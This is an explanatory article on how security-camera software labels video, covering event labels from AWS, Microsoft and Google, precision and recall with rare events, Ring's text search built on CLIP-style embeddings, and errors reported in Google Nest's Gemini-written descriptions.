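# Machine-learning video tagging and activity recognition in security cameras: accuracy, event labels and privacy

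## How a camera recording gets its labels

Video tagging software automatically labels what a security camera records. It adds tags such as "person", "vehicle" or "package" to the recording, each with a time attached. These tags are called event labels. Householders see them as phone alerts and as filters in an app. Shops, schools, railways and police forces use them to direct staff to a camera or to find one moment in weeks of old footage. The software relies on machine learning. Developers train a model on large numbers of pictures that people have already labelled, instead of writing rules for what a van looks like. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until it correctly labels most pictures outside that collection.

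Hardly anyone watches the recordings, which is the main reason for labelling them. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2019) cited Justice Department security experts who found that most people's attention drops below an acceptable level after only 20 minutes in front of monitors. There is also a lot of video. One minute at the fairly low resolution of 640 by 480 contains about half a billion pixels, and on a quiet street nearly all of them show an empty path. A labelling system therefore usually runs a quick test first and applies more demanding analysis only to the few seconds that pass it.

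### From motion to alert

Suppose a camera records a courier walking up a front path, putting a parcel on the step and leaving. *Amazon Rekognition introduces Streaming Video Events to provide real-time alerts* describes, step by step, one process for labelling such a recording. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, wrote it for companies that make cameras. Rekognition is AWS's image-analysis service.

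A motion detector built into the camera makes the first check. It reacts to a courier, but also to wind and rain. When it detects movement, the company that runs the camera service sends a trigger to AWS, which only then begins analysing the video. The company also chooses how much video to analyse for each trigger, from 1 to 120 seconds, with a default of 10. This limit controls cost but can leave out part of an event. Ten seconds from the first movement on the path may include the courier's arrival but end before the parcel touches the step.

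Next, object detection software takes single images from the video and returns a name for each thing it finds, a box around it and a confidence score. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the developer reference for still images, gives the example of a seaside picture labeled "lighthouse" with 98.5% confidence, "rock" with 79.2% and "sea" with 75.1%. AWS's service also returns broader labels, so a car is also labeled "vehicle" and "transportation". By default, it drops every label below 55% confidence.

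It is not safe to read such a score as the chance that the label is right, or to compare scores between products. The sample output in Microsoft's *Azure AI Video Indexer object detection*, the documentation for its video-labelling product, contains three sightings of cars, scored 0.47, 0.53 and 0.43 out of 1. AWS's default cut-off would discard all three if the two companies used the same scale, but there is no guarantee that they do.

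In a good frame of the courier, the software can label a person, a package and perhaps a van at the kerb, but it detects less in a poor frame. The live version of Video Indexer does not detect anything smaller than 35 by 35 pixels, and a parcel under someone's arm at the far end of a drive can easily be smaller than that. Microsoft also warns that the software may miss objects in the dark, in heavy rain or fog, or from a steep angle.

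Tracking connects the person in one frame with the same person in the next. Microsoft's live tracker gives each object an ID number and carries it from frame to frame by comparing appearance, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent images, with similar images getting similar numbers). If the courier passes behind a parked van, the tracker may lose the match and give the same courier a second ID. If the courier walks out of view and comes back with another parcel, the live tracker always assigns a new ID. The version for uploaded files can keep the same ID when an object returns. In Microsoft's sample, a car that appears in the first two and a half seconds has the same ID when it reappears at the three-minute mark.

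The simplest way to turn tracks into an event such as a delivery is with a rule. Microsoft's *Zone and line placement guide*, written for an Azure service that has since closed, explains two basic rules. An installer drew a zone or a line on the camera picture, and the software registered an event when a person's feet were inside the zone or crossed the line. Microsoft advised imagining the zone as a carpet on the floor. According to Microsoft, each event produced a record containing the coordinates of the box, the type of event, a pseudonymous ID and a confidence score. A delivery rule would combine several such facts in order: a person enters the porch zone, a package appears there, the person's track leaves, and the package stays in place for some seconds.

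Instead of a rule, a system can use a classifier, a model trained on labelled clips that assigns a label to a whole sequence of frames. A rule is easy to inspect but also easy to break. For example, a delivery rule that depends on a visible parcel fails if the courier leaves it hidden behind a flowerpot. A classifier tolerates more variation, but its mistakes are much harder to explain.

AWS's live service reports a person, a pet or a package and leaves the reader to infer what is happening. For example, AWS suggests that a smart speaker announce "Package detected at the front door" when a delivery person drops something off. A thief taking the parcel would also put a person and a package in view.

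The alert and storage happen at almost the same time. The notification contains the object's name, its bounding box, the time and a link to an enlarged image. The service also saves the frame in which the object first appeared, according to AWS's *Detecting labels in streaming video events*. The camera company's app shows the notification as a message on a phone. The label and its time can stay on file after the user dismisses the message, and a large enough collection of them works as an index to the footage. AWS recommends its labels for stored video to customers for this purpose.

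The chief technology officer of Abode Systems, a home-security company, told AWS that this left customers who would have received 100 motion notifications a day with two or three. The figure comes from a supplier's success story and measures only quantity. It doesn't show how many of the remaining notifications were correct, or whether any of the eliminated ones mattered.

Systems differ in where they run the detection that produces the labels. The motion detector is in the camera, but in AWS's design the labeling runs in the cloud. Newer and more expensive cameras can do some of the detection themselves. 3xLOGIC, a commercial security firm with more than 50,000 active cameras, uses the cloud service for a fleet in which many cameras cannot. Detection can also run on a computer on the premises. Microsoft's live analysis runs on the customer's own servers, which Microsoft says improves both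 speed and privacy, and in a house a hub on the home network can do the same job for a handful of cameras. The steps are much the same wherever they run, but the location affects who holds the footage in viewable form, because a detector has to decode a picture to label it.

### Objects, events, activities and judgements

The labels "vehicle", "delivery", "climbing a fence" and "suspicious" can all appear in the same typeface on a phone screen, but they require very different amounts of evidence.

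A vehicle is an object, so one clear frame is enough to identify it. Mistakes come from poor images and from objects that look alike. Microsoft warns that Video Indexer tends to label binders and brochures as "book" and may mistake a dark object in someone's hand for a weapon. These errors have consequences, but anyone who looks at the frame can usually correct them immediately.

A delivery is an event that the software infers from objects. A single frame of a person's hand on a parcel could show a delivery, a collection, a theft, or a resident putting out something to return. These events differ in whether the parcel was on the step before the person came and whether it was still there afterwards. A single frame can't show that, however sharp it is, but two frames a minute apart might.

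Climbing a fence is an activity, so the evidence for it is in the movement. Among the actions Stanley listed from the datasets that researchers use to train activity recognition, "walking towards" and "walking apart" can produce the same still image, as can "punch/slap" and "pat on the back" at some instants. Similarly, a person astride a fence in a still image may be climbing over it, coming back, or repairing it.

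According to *detect-labels*, an older AWS reference page, Amazon's labelling supported activities in video but not in still images. AWS has since added labels such as "cycling", "jumping" and "walking dog" to its still-image service. These activities can be recognised from a distinctive posture or object. A person on a moving bicycle looks like a cyclist in any single frame, but a frame of a person next to an open car door doesn't show whether they are getting in or out.

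Even when given video, the software may not analyse every frame. Google's labelling service samples one frame per second when it labels frame by frame, as does Microsoft's tool for summarising live footage. Microsoft warns that its tool can therefore miss or misread very brief events. Picking up a small parcel, for example, takes about a second. Limited training data has also been a handicap. Stanley reported in 2019 that collections of labelled video lagged behind collections of labelled photographs, though they were growing quickly. By then, Google had released a collection of six million YouTube videos sorted into 4,800 categories.

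"Suspicious" is a judgement that more frames cannot settle. A person on a fence may be a burglar or the owner without a key, and the facts that would decide it are not in the picture. One way vendors deal with this is to replace the judgement with something a computer can measure. Among the products in Stanley's survey, "loitering" meant staying inside a marked area for longer than a set time. That label is testable, but a person chose the time limit, and someone waiting for a friend can exceed it too.

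The other way is for a vendor to claim outright that its software can make the judgement. Stanley cited a company that said it could identify shoplifters before they stole anything, from "fidgeting, restlessness and other potentially suspicious body language". He took the vendors' claims largely at face value to map where the industry was heading, and warned that many products would fall well short of them. A claim like this one is also hard to check in principle. Two reviewers will nearly always agree on whether a clip shows a vehicle, but they may disagree on whether it shows suspicious fidgeting, and then there is no right answer to compare the software's label with.

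### The label lists open to developers

A company that sells a camera app can rent a detector from a cloud provider instead of training its own, but the provider's list of labels then limits what the app can report. Most of these lists are fixed label sets, so the software can report only events chosen in advance. The three large providers' lists differ considerably, and several of the services are being phased out.

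| Service | What it labels | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition, live video | People, packages and pets | Closed to new customers since 30 April 2026 |
| Amazon Rekognition, stored video | Objects, events, concepts and activities | Available |
| Google Video Intelligence API | Objects, locations, activities, animal species, products and more | Deprecated since 14 September 2026, with shutdown due on 14 September 2027 |
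| Microsoft Azure AI Video Indexer, uploaded files | About 65 kinds of object in its object-detection list | Available |
| Microsoft Azure AI Video Indexer, live video | People and vehicles, plus whatever the customer describes | In preview since November 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure Spatial Analysis | People and vehicles, with zone and line events | Retired on 30 March 2025 |

Amazon's list of labels for live cameras is very short and clearly designed for front doors. It covers whether a person is present, but not who the person is; face search is a separate function. The list for stored video is much broader, and the examples in AWS's *StartLabelDetection* include trees, weddings and a person getting out of a car.

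Microsoft's object list for uploaded files includes broccoli, a surfboard, a toaster and a teddy bear, but not a package or a truck. A system using that list might label the courier's parcel a suitcase or not label it at all. In its comparison with Spatial Analysis, Microsoft says the same product can detect more than 1,000 objects, so a product's advertised object count is a poor guide to what any one feature will return.

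Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels* explains that the service labels the whole frame, while a separate object-tracking feature draws boxes around objects. A clip of a train at a crossing yields "train", "transportation" and "railroad crossing", each with a time segment. These labels are enough for finding the clip again, but they can't support a rule about the porch because they don't record where in the picture the object was.

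AWS lets accounts that used the live service within the previous 12 months keep it, and directs everyone else to label individual frames with the still-image service, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. The still-image service labels objects and the few activities that show in a single picture, so developers who use it have to build the tracking and the event rules separately. Amazon also no longer supplies its ready-made tool for following people through a video, People Pathing. The end-of-support notice in *AWS.Rekognition*, part of the documentation for the aws-elixir programming library, gave 31 October 2025 as the tool's last date.

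Google and Microsoft are steering customers away from fixed lists of labels. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* recommends moving to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Microsoft's catalogue lists people and vehicles as the only built-in labels in its live product, and customers add the rest in ordinary words. Since January 2026 they have been able to describe a whole situation as well as an object, and since March 2026 they have been able to include an object's attributes, as in Microsoft's example, "person wearing a hard hat".

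Users can also search old recordings in their own words instead of choosing from the list of labels. They type any description, such as "man with a blue trolley", and the software compares an embedding of the phrase with embeddings of the stored images, then returns the clips that fit best. No one has to define a label for blue trolleys in advance.

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, writes a description of the clip, such as "A courier leaves a parcel by the door and walks away."

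### Precision, recall and rare events

The software can report an event that did not happen, which is a false positive, or miss one that did. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that the software reports. A system that sends an alert for every clip has perfect recall but very low precision. Precision can also be perfect when recall is very low, as when a system sends only one alert in a year and that alert is correct.

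Reducing missed detections usually increases false alarms, and developers set the balance with the confidence cut-off. Microsoft's Video Indexer, for example, leaves doubtful weapon detections out of its normal display and keeps them in a separate file for "recall oriented tasks", in which a miss is worse than a false alarm. Microsoft's sample entry is a "handgun" detected with a confidence of 0.063 for about a twenty-fourth of a second. Someone searching for a gunman after a shooting might want to check that frame, but nobody would want a phone alert about it.

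How often an event happens matters as much as how good the software is. If 10 out of 10,000 clips show a theft, software with a recall of 90% catches 9 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also wrongly raises an alert on 2% of the 9,990 clips without a theft, which is about 200 false alerts.

| | Clip shows a theft | Clip shows no theft |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 200 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,790 |

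Of roughly 209 alerts, 9 are correct, a precision of a little over 4%, so a theft alert from this system is probably false.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. This system handles 98% of clips correctly, but a system that never sent an alert, and so caught no thieves, would handle 99.9% correctly.

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, because the software would catch one more theft but still raise the same 200 false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase precision to about 8%. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could raise only one false alarm in every 1,110 ordinary clips. The original software is nearly useless for theft alerts, but with the same recall and false-alarm rate it would be useful for a more common event. If a parcel appeared in 1,000 of the 10,000 clips, the software would get 900 right and raise 180 false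 alarms, a precision of 83%.

False alarms also waste people's time. Operators in monitoring centres like those that 3xLOGIC supplies have to treat every notification as real, so someone has to open and dismiss 200 clips for the 200 false theft alerts. At home, the camera's owner is more likely to stop checking the alerts.

To do this arithmetic for a real product, a buyer needs its recall and false-alarm rate under conditions like their own. Providers do not always supply these figures. Microsoft reports that its live detection of people and vehicles achieved "high recall and high precision" in internal tests at airports, in car parks and on city streets, but gives no numbers. Because no standard benchmark existed for its written summaries, it had independent evaluators review about 100 videos. It reports that the average score was high but does not give the score.

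Accuracy is even harder to establish for labels that customers write themselves. A provider can test "person" once, on thousands of clips, and the result is useful to every customer. But when a shop manager types in a new situation to detect, nobody has measured how often the software gets it right, so the manager has to judge its accuracy from the alerts.

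## Amazon Ring: event alerts and text search of recordings

Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, labels recordings in two ways. Its alerts use a short, fixed set of labels, much like the AWS list for front doors. Since October 2024, customers have also been able to type a description and get back clips that seem to match it. The two features use different kinds of model and make different kinds of error. For example, a package alert can miss a parcel, and a search for "Amazon truck" once returned a clip of a rabbit hutch.

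### Alerts from a short list

Ring calls its labelled notifications Smart Alerts. Ring's *Setting up Smart Alerts* lists three specific labels, plus "other motion" for all remaining movement.

| Label | What triggers it | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone near the camera, within the owner's chosen zones | All cameras and doorbells |
| Vehicle | A car, truck or other vehicle entering a chosen zone | 28 listed models |
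| Package | A parcel put down inside a "package zone" | All doorbells except the Peephole Cam |

The owner decides whether each label leads to a notification, a recording or both. An owner who stops recording vehicles will have no vehicle clips to find in later searches.

Ring has no separate label for animals, so a cat on the lawn counts as other motion. In *Ring's video history search is super handy for tracking my cat*, a hands-on review for The Verge, Tuohy (2024) noted that Ring lagged behind Google Nest, Arlo and Wyze because it offered no alerts for pets or vehicles. Ring has since added vehicle alerts.

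The package label is the narrowest. According to Ring's *How to Get Package Alerts*, the courier has to put the parcel down inside the zone, and detection is most reliable within seven feet of the doorbell. The software detects medium and large boxes best and may miss envelopes, tubes, small boxes and food. If someone rings the bell just after a delivery, the timeline shows a doorbell event instead of a package event, so the list of package events can omit deliveries. Owners can adjust a sensitivity setting to trade missed deliveries against unwanted alerts, but Ring gives no figures for it, so they have to find a good level by trial and error.

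Ring launched package alerts in September 2021, together with Custom Event Alerts, which let owners of one battery-powered camera create their own detectors (Ring, 2021). The current list of Smart Alerts does not include Custom Event Alerts.

Ring's newer alerts mostly don't use a fixed list of event labels. TechRadar's *Is that a burglar in your home, or just the dog?* (2025) reported that Ring began sending written descriptions to customers in the United States and Canada in 2025. One of Ring's examples is "A dog is tearing up paper towels on the rug." Android Authority's *Ring camera owners are getting some major upgrades in 2026* (2026) described later alerts that focus on unusual activity. Ring bases these on the written descriptions and warns that the number of events can affect them, presumably because a camera with few recordings offers little basis for comparison. Another feature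 merges similar events into one alert. Familiar Faces adds the names of people the owner has tagged, and Active Warnings speaks to visitors and mentions details such as shirt colour.

Ring's event alerts and text search require a subscription. Ring currently sells three plans: Solo for one device, Multi for all of a customer's devices, and AI Pro, which adds more features. Solo includes Smart Alerts. Text search requires AI Pro, according to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*. Amazon previously included person, package and vehicle alerts in its Basic plan, at $4.99 a month, and search in its Premium plan, at $19.99 a month.

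### Searching by description

*Ring Launches AI-Powered Smart Video Search* (Kuhn, 2024) announced the search as a public beta on 9 October 2024. Kuhn, who ran Ring's subscription business, suggested queries such as "raccoon in the backyard last night" and "red bicycle in the driveway". Users could search by animal, location, package, person, time, vehicle and weather, and by a few activities such as jumping, running, playing and riding.

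Ring has since shortened the name to Video Search. A query can be up to 200 characters long, according to Ring's *Getting started with Video Search*, and the owner has to turn the feature on for each camera. It analyses pictures but not sound, Kuhn told Tuohy, and it could search up to 180 days of recordings. Even on cameras that record continuously, it searches only clips triggered by motion, so it can't find a recorded event that didn't set off the motion detector.

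The search was first available in the United States. TechRadar's *You can now use AI to search for specific events* later reported its arrival in the United Kingdom, and ChannelNews' *Ring Launches AI-Powered Smart Video Search* reported its arrival in Australia and New Zealand. Ring opened it to Nordic customers in English. The search now works in seven languages. Ring does not offer it in Illinois, citing state legislation. Owners have to switch off end-to-end encryption to use it. People with shared access to an owner's camera cannot use the search, according to another regional edition of Ring's *Getting started with Video Search*.

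Customers with Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's voice assistant, can also ask for clips aloud and watch them on an Echo Show or Fire TV. Amazon's examples are "Show me packages delivered to my front door today" and "Did you see any black cats?" Ring warns that typed searches phrased as questions may return nothing, so Alexa+ presumably rewrites spoken questions before searching, though Amazon does not describe that step.

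Ring deliberately blocks some searches. Kuhn's announcement said moderation stops searches for "offensive, inappropriate, or harmful content", and Kuhn told Tuohy that the restrictions covered derogatory terms and explicit language. Ring has not published a list of blocked words. Its support page lists profanity and discriminatory language alongside searches that may fail for other reasons: misspelled words, vague descriptions, small or fast-moving objects, and "specific people or characteristics". The last item is hard to interpret, since reviewers got results for "man with beard". GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that the search cannot identify a person or an animal by name.

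### How a phrase finds a clip

Person and package alerts use classifiers, which determine whether a person or package is in view. Maciek Tegi, a product manager at Ring, told Tuohy that the search uses two models instead. One turns the typed words into an embedding (a list of numbers), the other does the same for video frames, and the software matches the two.

The best-known published method of this type is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both produce lists of numbers of the same length. In each training step, the encoders processed 32,768 pictures and their texts, which can be paired in more than a billion ways, nearly all of them wrong. Training adjusted the encoders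 so that each picture's numbers moved closer to those of its own text and further from those of the other texts. As a result, a photograph of a red truck and the words "red truck" get similar numbers, even though nobody defined a label for red trucks.

Closeness here means cosine similarity. If q is the list of numbers (the vector) for the query and v is the vector for a frame, then

cosine similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ × ‖v‖)

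The top part multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the vectors point in the same direction.

In a simplified example, an archive holds three clips, and each vector has only three numbers, standing roughly for redness, vehicles and animals. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none has such a plain meaning.) The owner types "red truck", which the text encoder turns into (3, 4, 0), a vector of length √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.

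| Clip | Vector v | q · v | Length of v | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: red truck | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 3 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
| Tuesday: blue van with a dog beside it | (1, 8, 4) | 35 | 9 | 35 / 45 = 0.78 |
| Wednesday: ginger cat | (3, 0, 4) | 9 | 5 | 9 / 25 = 0.36 |

The truck ranks first, followed by the van and then the cat. If the scores were not divided by length, the van would have ranked first by a wide margin just because its numbers are larger. The app then shows the top-ranked clips.

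A system can compute the picture vectors in advance and encode only the query at search time. This fits what reviewers saw with Ring's app, which spent a few minutes analysing old clips once and then searched quickly. GeekWire also found that a clip starts playing at the moment that matches the query, which suggests that Ring stores a separate vector for each frame or short stretch of video. A picture doesn't show the date it was taken, and Ring tells customers to try a different date format if they get an error, so the software most likely extracts any date from the query and uses it as a filter.

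These details are inferences. Ring has disclosed that it uses two models and matches numbers, but it hasn't named the models or said how it compares the numbers, how many frames it samples or where it cuts off the results. Cosine similarity is the likely method because CLIP and the many models derived from it use it.

### What reviewers typed

Tuohy, a GeekWire reviewer, and a Tom's Guide reviewer (*I just tried Ring's new AI Smart Video Search feature*) tried the search on their own cameras around its launch.

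| Reviewer | Query | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| GeekWire | "raccoon", then "raccoons" | Clips of one animal, then of several |
| Tom's Guide | "FedEx Truck"; "raccoon in yard at night" | The right clips |
| Tom's Guide | "pickup truck in the rain" | The reviewer's own pickup |
| Tom's Guide | Specific car models | No result |
| Tuohy | "cat today" | Several clips, which placed the cat in the backyard ten minutes earlier |
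| Tuohy | "Amazon truck" | A rabbit hutch |
| Tuohy | "Amazon delivery person" | Real deliveries, apparently found by the courier's blue vest |
| Tuohy | Possums and raccoons | Mostly the cat, the dog and squirrels, with a few blurry possums |
| Tuohy | "red sweater front door" | Various visitors wearing red |

The Tom's Guide reviewer was "blown away" and had not seen a single mismatch. Tuohy thought the search had "largely worked well" but got many false positives for wild animals. Both can be right about the same software because, as with theft alerts, results get worse when the thing being searched for is rare. GeekWire's archive was full of raccoons trying to get in through a cat door, so the search had plenty of correct clips to put at the top. Tuohy's backyard had many squirrels but few possums, and the high camera that did catch a possum produced a blurred picture.

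Reviewers ran these trials over a few days, and none reported how many results were right or wrong. The trials also give little evidence about recall, because someone who searches for raccoons doesn't see the clips the software missed unless they watch the whole archive. Tuohy knew that the search had missed Amazon deliveries only because the doorbell had already sent alerts about them. Ring doesn't provide these figures in its launch announcement or on its support page, which states that the subjects named at launch give "the highest accuracy".

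Radford and colleagues tested CLIP itself on 515 still images from 12 outdoor surveillance videos. When CLIP had to pick the right description of a scene from at least six, it was correct 91.8% of the time. When they added a description that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added description 40.7% of the time. Its results were close to random when it had to detect whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in a corner.

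Ring's models are newer and may well be much better; reviewers had no trouble finding a blue shirt or a white dog. But the pattern in CLIP's errors matters for home cameras, because a home archive holds thousands of similar pictures of the same drive and the same door, and the query is nearly always about a detail that differs between them. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP poor at telling car models apart, and Ring's search failed only on car models when Tom's Guide tested it.

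### Queries that this method handles badly

The most basic weakness is that some clip always ranks first, even when none matches the query. Suppose the owner of the three-clip archive types "horse", and the text encoder produces (0, 0, 1). The similarities are 0.33 for the truck, 0.44 for the van and 0.80 for the cat. No clip shows a horse, but the cat ranks first, with a higher score than the blue van got for "red truck".

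One remedy is to hide every result that scores below a cut-off. Ring must do something like this, since it has a "No Results" screen, and Tuohy saw clips marked "possibly related" after the relevant ones. But the cut-off is hard to choose. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which used CLIP to find test images for automated driving, concluded that no single fixed cut-off would work, because the range of scores changes with the query.

 

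Its solution was to estimate a separate cut-off for each query by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores. That can work when only some of the images match, but it helps little when none do. *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (2024) describes a related problem. CLIP could sort pictures of dogs and people with 99.5% accuracy when it compared each picture with two descriptions. A search compares many pictures with one description, and the uneven range of the scores could then push a wrong picture to the top.

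Ring sorts search results by relevance unless the user changes the setting, so the top result is often not the clip the owner wants. Someone who has lost a cat wants the latest sighting, but a sharp picture from last month can appear above a blurred one from this morning. Sorting by date can put an irrelevant clip first. In the three-clip archive, a search for "red truck" would show Wednesday's cat at the top unless a cut-off had already removed it. GeekWire likewise saw a difference between searches for "raccoon" and "raccoons" only when the results were sorted by relevance.

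The raccoon test is encouraging, but telling one animal from several is easier than counting them. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) found that standard CLIP often retrieved pictures with the wrong number of objects. A search for "nine hearts" could return a picture of eleven hearts with the figure 9 printed on it. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) also concluded that CLIP models handle quantity poorly, although it tested them on specially constructed pictures. An owner who types "three people at the door" will probably also see groups of other sizes.

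Models of this type handle negation worse. Searching for "driveway with no car" would be useful for finding out when a car left, but *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that these models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to choose the correct description of a picture from four. The original CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something present, but only 3% when it named something absent. Guessing would have scored 25%. Larger models did no better. A likely cause is that the captions used for training rarely mention what isn't in a photograph. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation.

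The loss in actual searches was smaller. When Alhamoud and colleagues added negations to ordinary search queries, the share of searches with the right picture in the top five fell by about 7% for three of the models they tested. For one model, the fall reached 23% on a harder set in which pairs of pictures differed by a single object. These figures may overstate the problem, because *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that such tests can count a picture as wrong when it fits the query but isn't the one the test-makers had in mind. It also presents a way to steer CLIP towards understanding negation without retraining it. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports modest gains from a different method, with its best model putting the right picture first in 46.3% of searches, up from 43.8%. None of the three reviewers reported trying a negative query on Ring, so it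 is unclear how much of this applies there.

The order of events is the hardest thing for a security camera to recognize. A single frame of a man bending over a parcel can't distinguish a delivery from a theft, so a system that gives each frame its own vector matches it about equally well to "a man left a parcel" and "a man took a parcel". Averaging the frames doesn't help, because the average is the same whether they run forwards or backwards. Alhamoud and colleagues used this common shortcut, representing each video by the average of four frames.

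For years, standard tests failed to reveal this weakness. Du, Liu and Jin (2024), in *Reversed in Time*, checked 100 videos from a widely used test set and found that only 10% of the descriptions depended on the order of events. They built a harder test by playing videos backwards, so that someone opening a laptop became someone closing it. Models trained on single frames had done well on the older tests, but on this one they did significantly worse than models trained on several frames in order. *Chirality in Action* (2025) instead collected videos of naturally opposite actions, such as getting into and out of a car. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) used such pairs to test search, and its adapted version of a newer type of model was consistently better than the original at picking the right one of each pair. So the problem is not inherent in searching video by text, but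 Ring has not disclosed whether its models take the order of frames into account.

Until it does, an owner who wants to know who took a parcel is probably safer finding the package event on the timeline and watching the clips of people that come after it than searching for "man taking parcel". The timeline won't show a package event if the courier rang the bell, because the doorbell event replaces it.

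## Google Nest: written descriptions of events by Gemini

Nest is Google's range of home cameras and doorbells. For years its software labelled recordings from a short fixed list, much as Ring's Smart Alerts do. In October 2025 Google began offering subscribers a sentence about each event, written by Gemini. According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a clip that would once have been labelled "activity or animal detected" might now be described as "dog barking and digging in garden".

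The sentence replaces the old label's single vague claim with four: that the animal is a dog, that it is barking, that it is digging, and that it is in a garden. Customers pay for the extra detail, but it also means the software can be wrong in more ways.

The descriptions come only with the Advanced plan of Google Home Premium, which Google sells in 20 countries. The plan cost $20 a month at launch, according to *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* (Whitwam, 2025), a test for the technology site Ars Technica. Subscribers to the $10 plan kept the old labels.

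### How Gemini turns a clip into a sentence

Google told Whitwam that it sends Gemini only event clips, not all of a camera's video. The older detector therefore still affects what Gemini describes. Owners can see the two stages on their phones, where an alert may first read "Person seen" and later change to "Person rides bike outside". In November 2025 Google stopped describing clips in which the software had detected only generic motion, according to its release notes (Google, 2026). If the detector misses a person, Gemini may not write a description.

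Google has not published the design of the Nest system, but vision-language models generally work like this. The software picks some frames from the clip and divides each into small patches. An image encoder turns the patches into embeddings, and a language model receives these together with a written instruction, such as a request to describe the main event. The model then produces the description roughly one word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the frames and the words so far. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these steps (the upright bar means "given"):

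P(sentence | frames) = P(word 1 | frames) × P(word 2 | word 1, frames) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, frames) × …

Suppose a large brown dog crosses a dim room, and the description so far is just "A". The model might give "deer" a probability of 0.50, "dog" 0.45 and all other words together 0.05 (these numbers are made up). If it picks the most probable word, it writes "deer", and the rest of the sentence then has to fit that word.

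The finished sentence is the same whether "deer" had a probability of 0.50 or 0.99. A detector with the same two scores and a 55% cut-off would report neither animal, and the owner would see a broader label or none. Gemini can also write "an animal", but if it did so whenever no specific animal had a high probability, the description would often give the owner no more information than the old label.

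The accuracy of a description also depends on how many frames Gemini receives from a Nest clip, which Google hasn't disclosed. If the frames are a second apart, one may show a man bending over a parcel and the next may show him turning away. The labels "person" and "package" don't specify whether he left the parcel or took it, but a written description has to say what he did. Gemini will probably write "leaves a package", because that describes far more doorstep scenes than "takes a package".

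At launch, Gemini based its descriptions only on the pictures. McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, reported that Google was adding sounds to the descriptions in June 2026. The help page now lists nine kinds of sound, including footsteps, breaking glass, screaming and gunshots. But sound alone doesn't start a recording, so if a window breaks out of the camera's view and nothing moves in the picture, the owner won't get a description of breaking glass.

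### The daily summary and questions about the past

Every evening subscribers receive a Home Brief, a short account of the day. Google told Whitwam that Gemini writes it by condensing the day's clip descriptions. It doesn't go back to the video, so a mistake in a description can pass into the summary.

Even a low error rate adds up over a day. If each description has a 95% chance of being right and a camera records 30 events, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the summary would draw on at least one wrong description roughly four days out of five. This assumes that errors are independent, which they usually aren't, because Gemini will probably repeat a mistake, such as labeling a dog as a deer, when the same animal returns. Errors then fall on fewer days, but those days contain several, and a summary that mentions three deer sounds more convincing than one that mentions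 a single deer.

Owners can also ask about archived video through Ask Home, a chat box in Google's app. Google's examples include "Recent delivery", "Did something eat my plants?" and "Who let the dogs out?" The first only requires finding a clip, while the last requires working out a cause, possibly from one clip of someone leaving a gate open and another, minutes later, of dogs on the pavement. Since March 2026, subscribers have also been able to ask about the live picture, for example whether the bins are out.

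Ask Home finds events by their written descriptions, whereas Ring's search compares the embedding of a query directly with those of video frames. If Gemini described a fox as a cat, someone searching for the fox with Ask Home may therefore not find the clip. Wrong answers from a chatbot can also be harder to notice. When Ring's search returned a rabbit hutch for "Amazon truck", anyone could see the mistake, but a chatbot can answer that no parcel came and give the owner no clip to check. Whitwam got an answer of this kind, although the archive contained a clip with the description "person delivers package". Otherwise, Whitwam found that Ask Home could usually retrieve a clip if the question was specific.

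### What testers saw in 2025

Whitwam used one indoor and a couple of outdoor Nest cameras with the default AI features, mainly to watch dogs. The first daily summary reported that a deer had "unexpectedly" entered the family room. The animal was a dog, and more false reports of deer followed. The word "unexpectedly" suggests that the software had enough general knowledge to treat a deer indoors as unusual. But if it wrote the summary from text alone, it had no image to check, so it described the deer's entry as unexpected instead of correcting the error.

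9to5Google's own reviewer found mostly minor mistakes, but the technology site also relayed The Verge's report of two more serious failures. Gemini called a shotgun in the homeowner's hands a "garden tool", and it did not mention a knife in its summary.

| What the camera recorded | What Gemini described | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A dog indoors | A deer | Whitwam |
| A dog, or an empty room | A person | Whitwam |
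| A dog toy | A cat lying in the sun | Whitwam |
| A couple of birds | A raccoon | Whitwam |
| One person | Several people | Whitwam |
| A person in the backyard holding anything | Yardwork | Whitwam |
| Someone using a leaf blower | A leaf blower, then a rake | 9to5Google |
| The homeowner carrying a shotgun | A person with a "garden tool" | The Verge |

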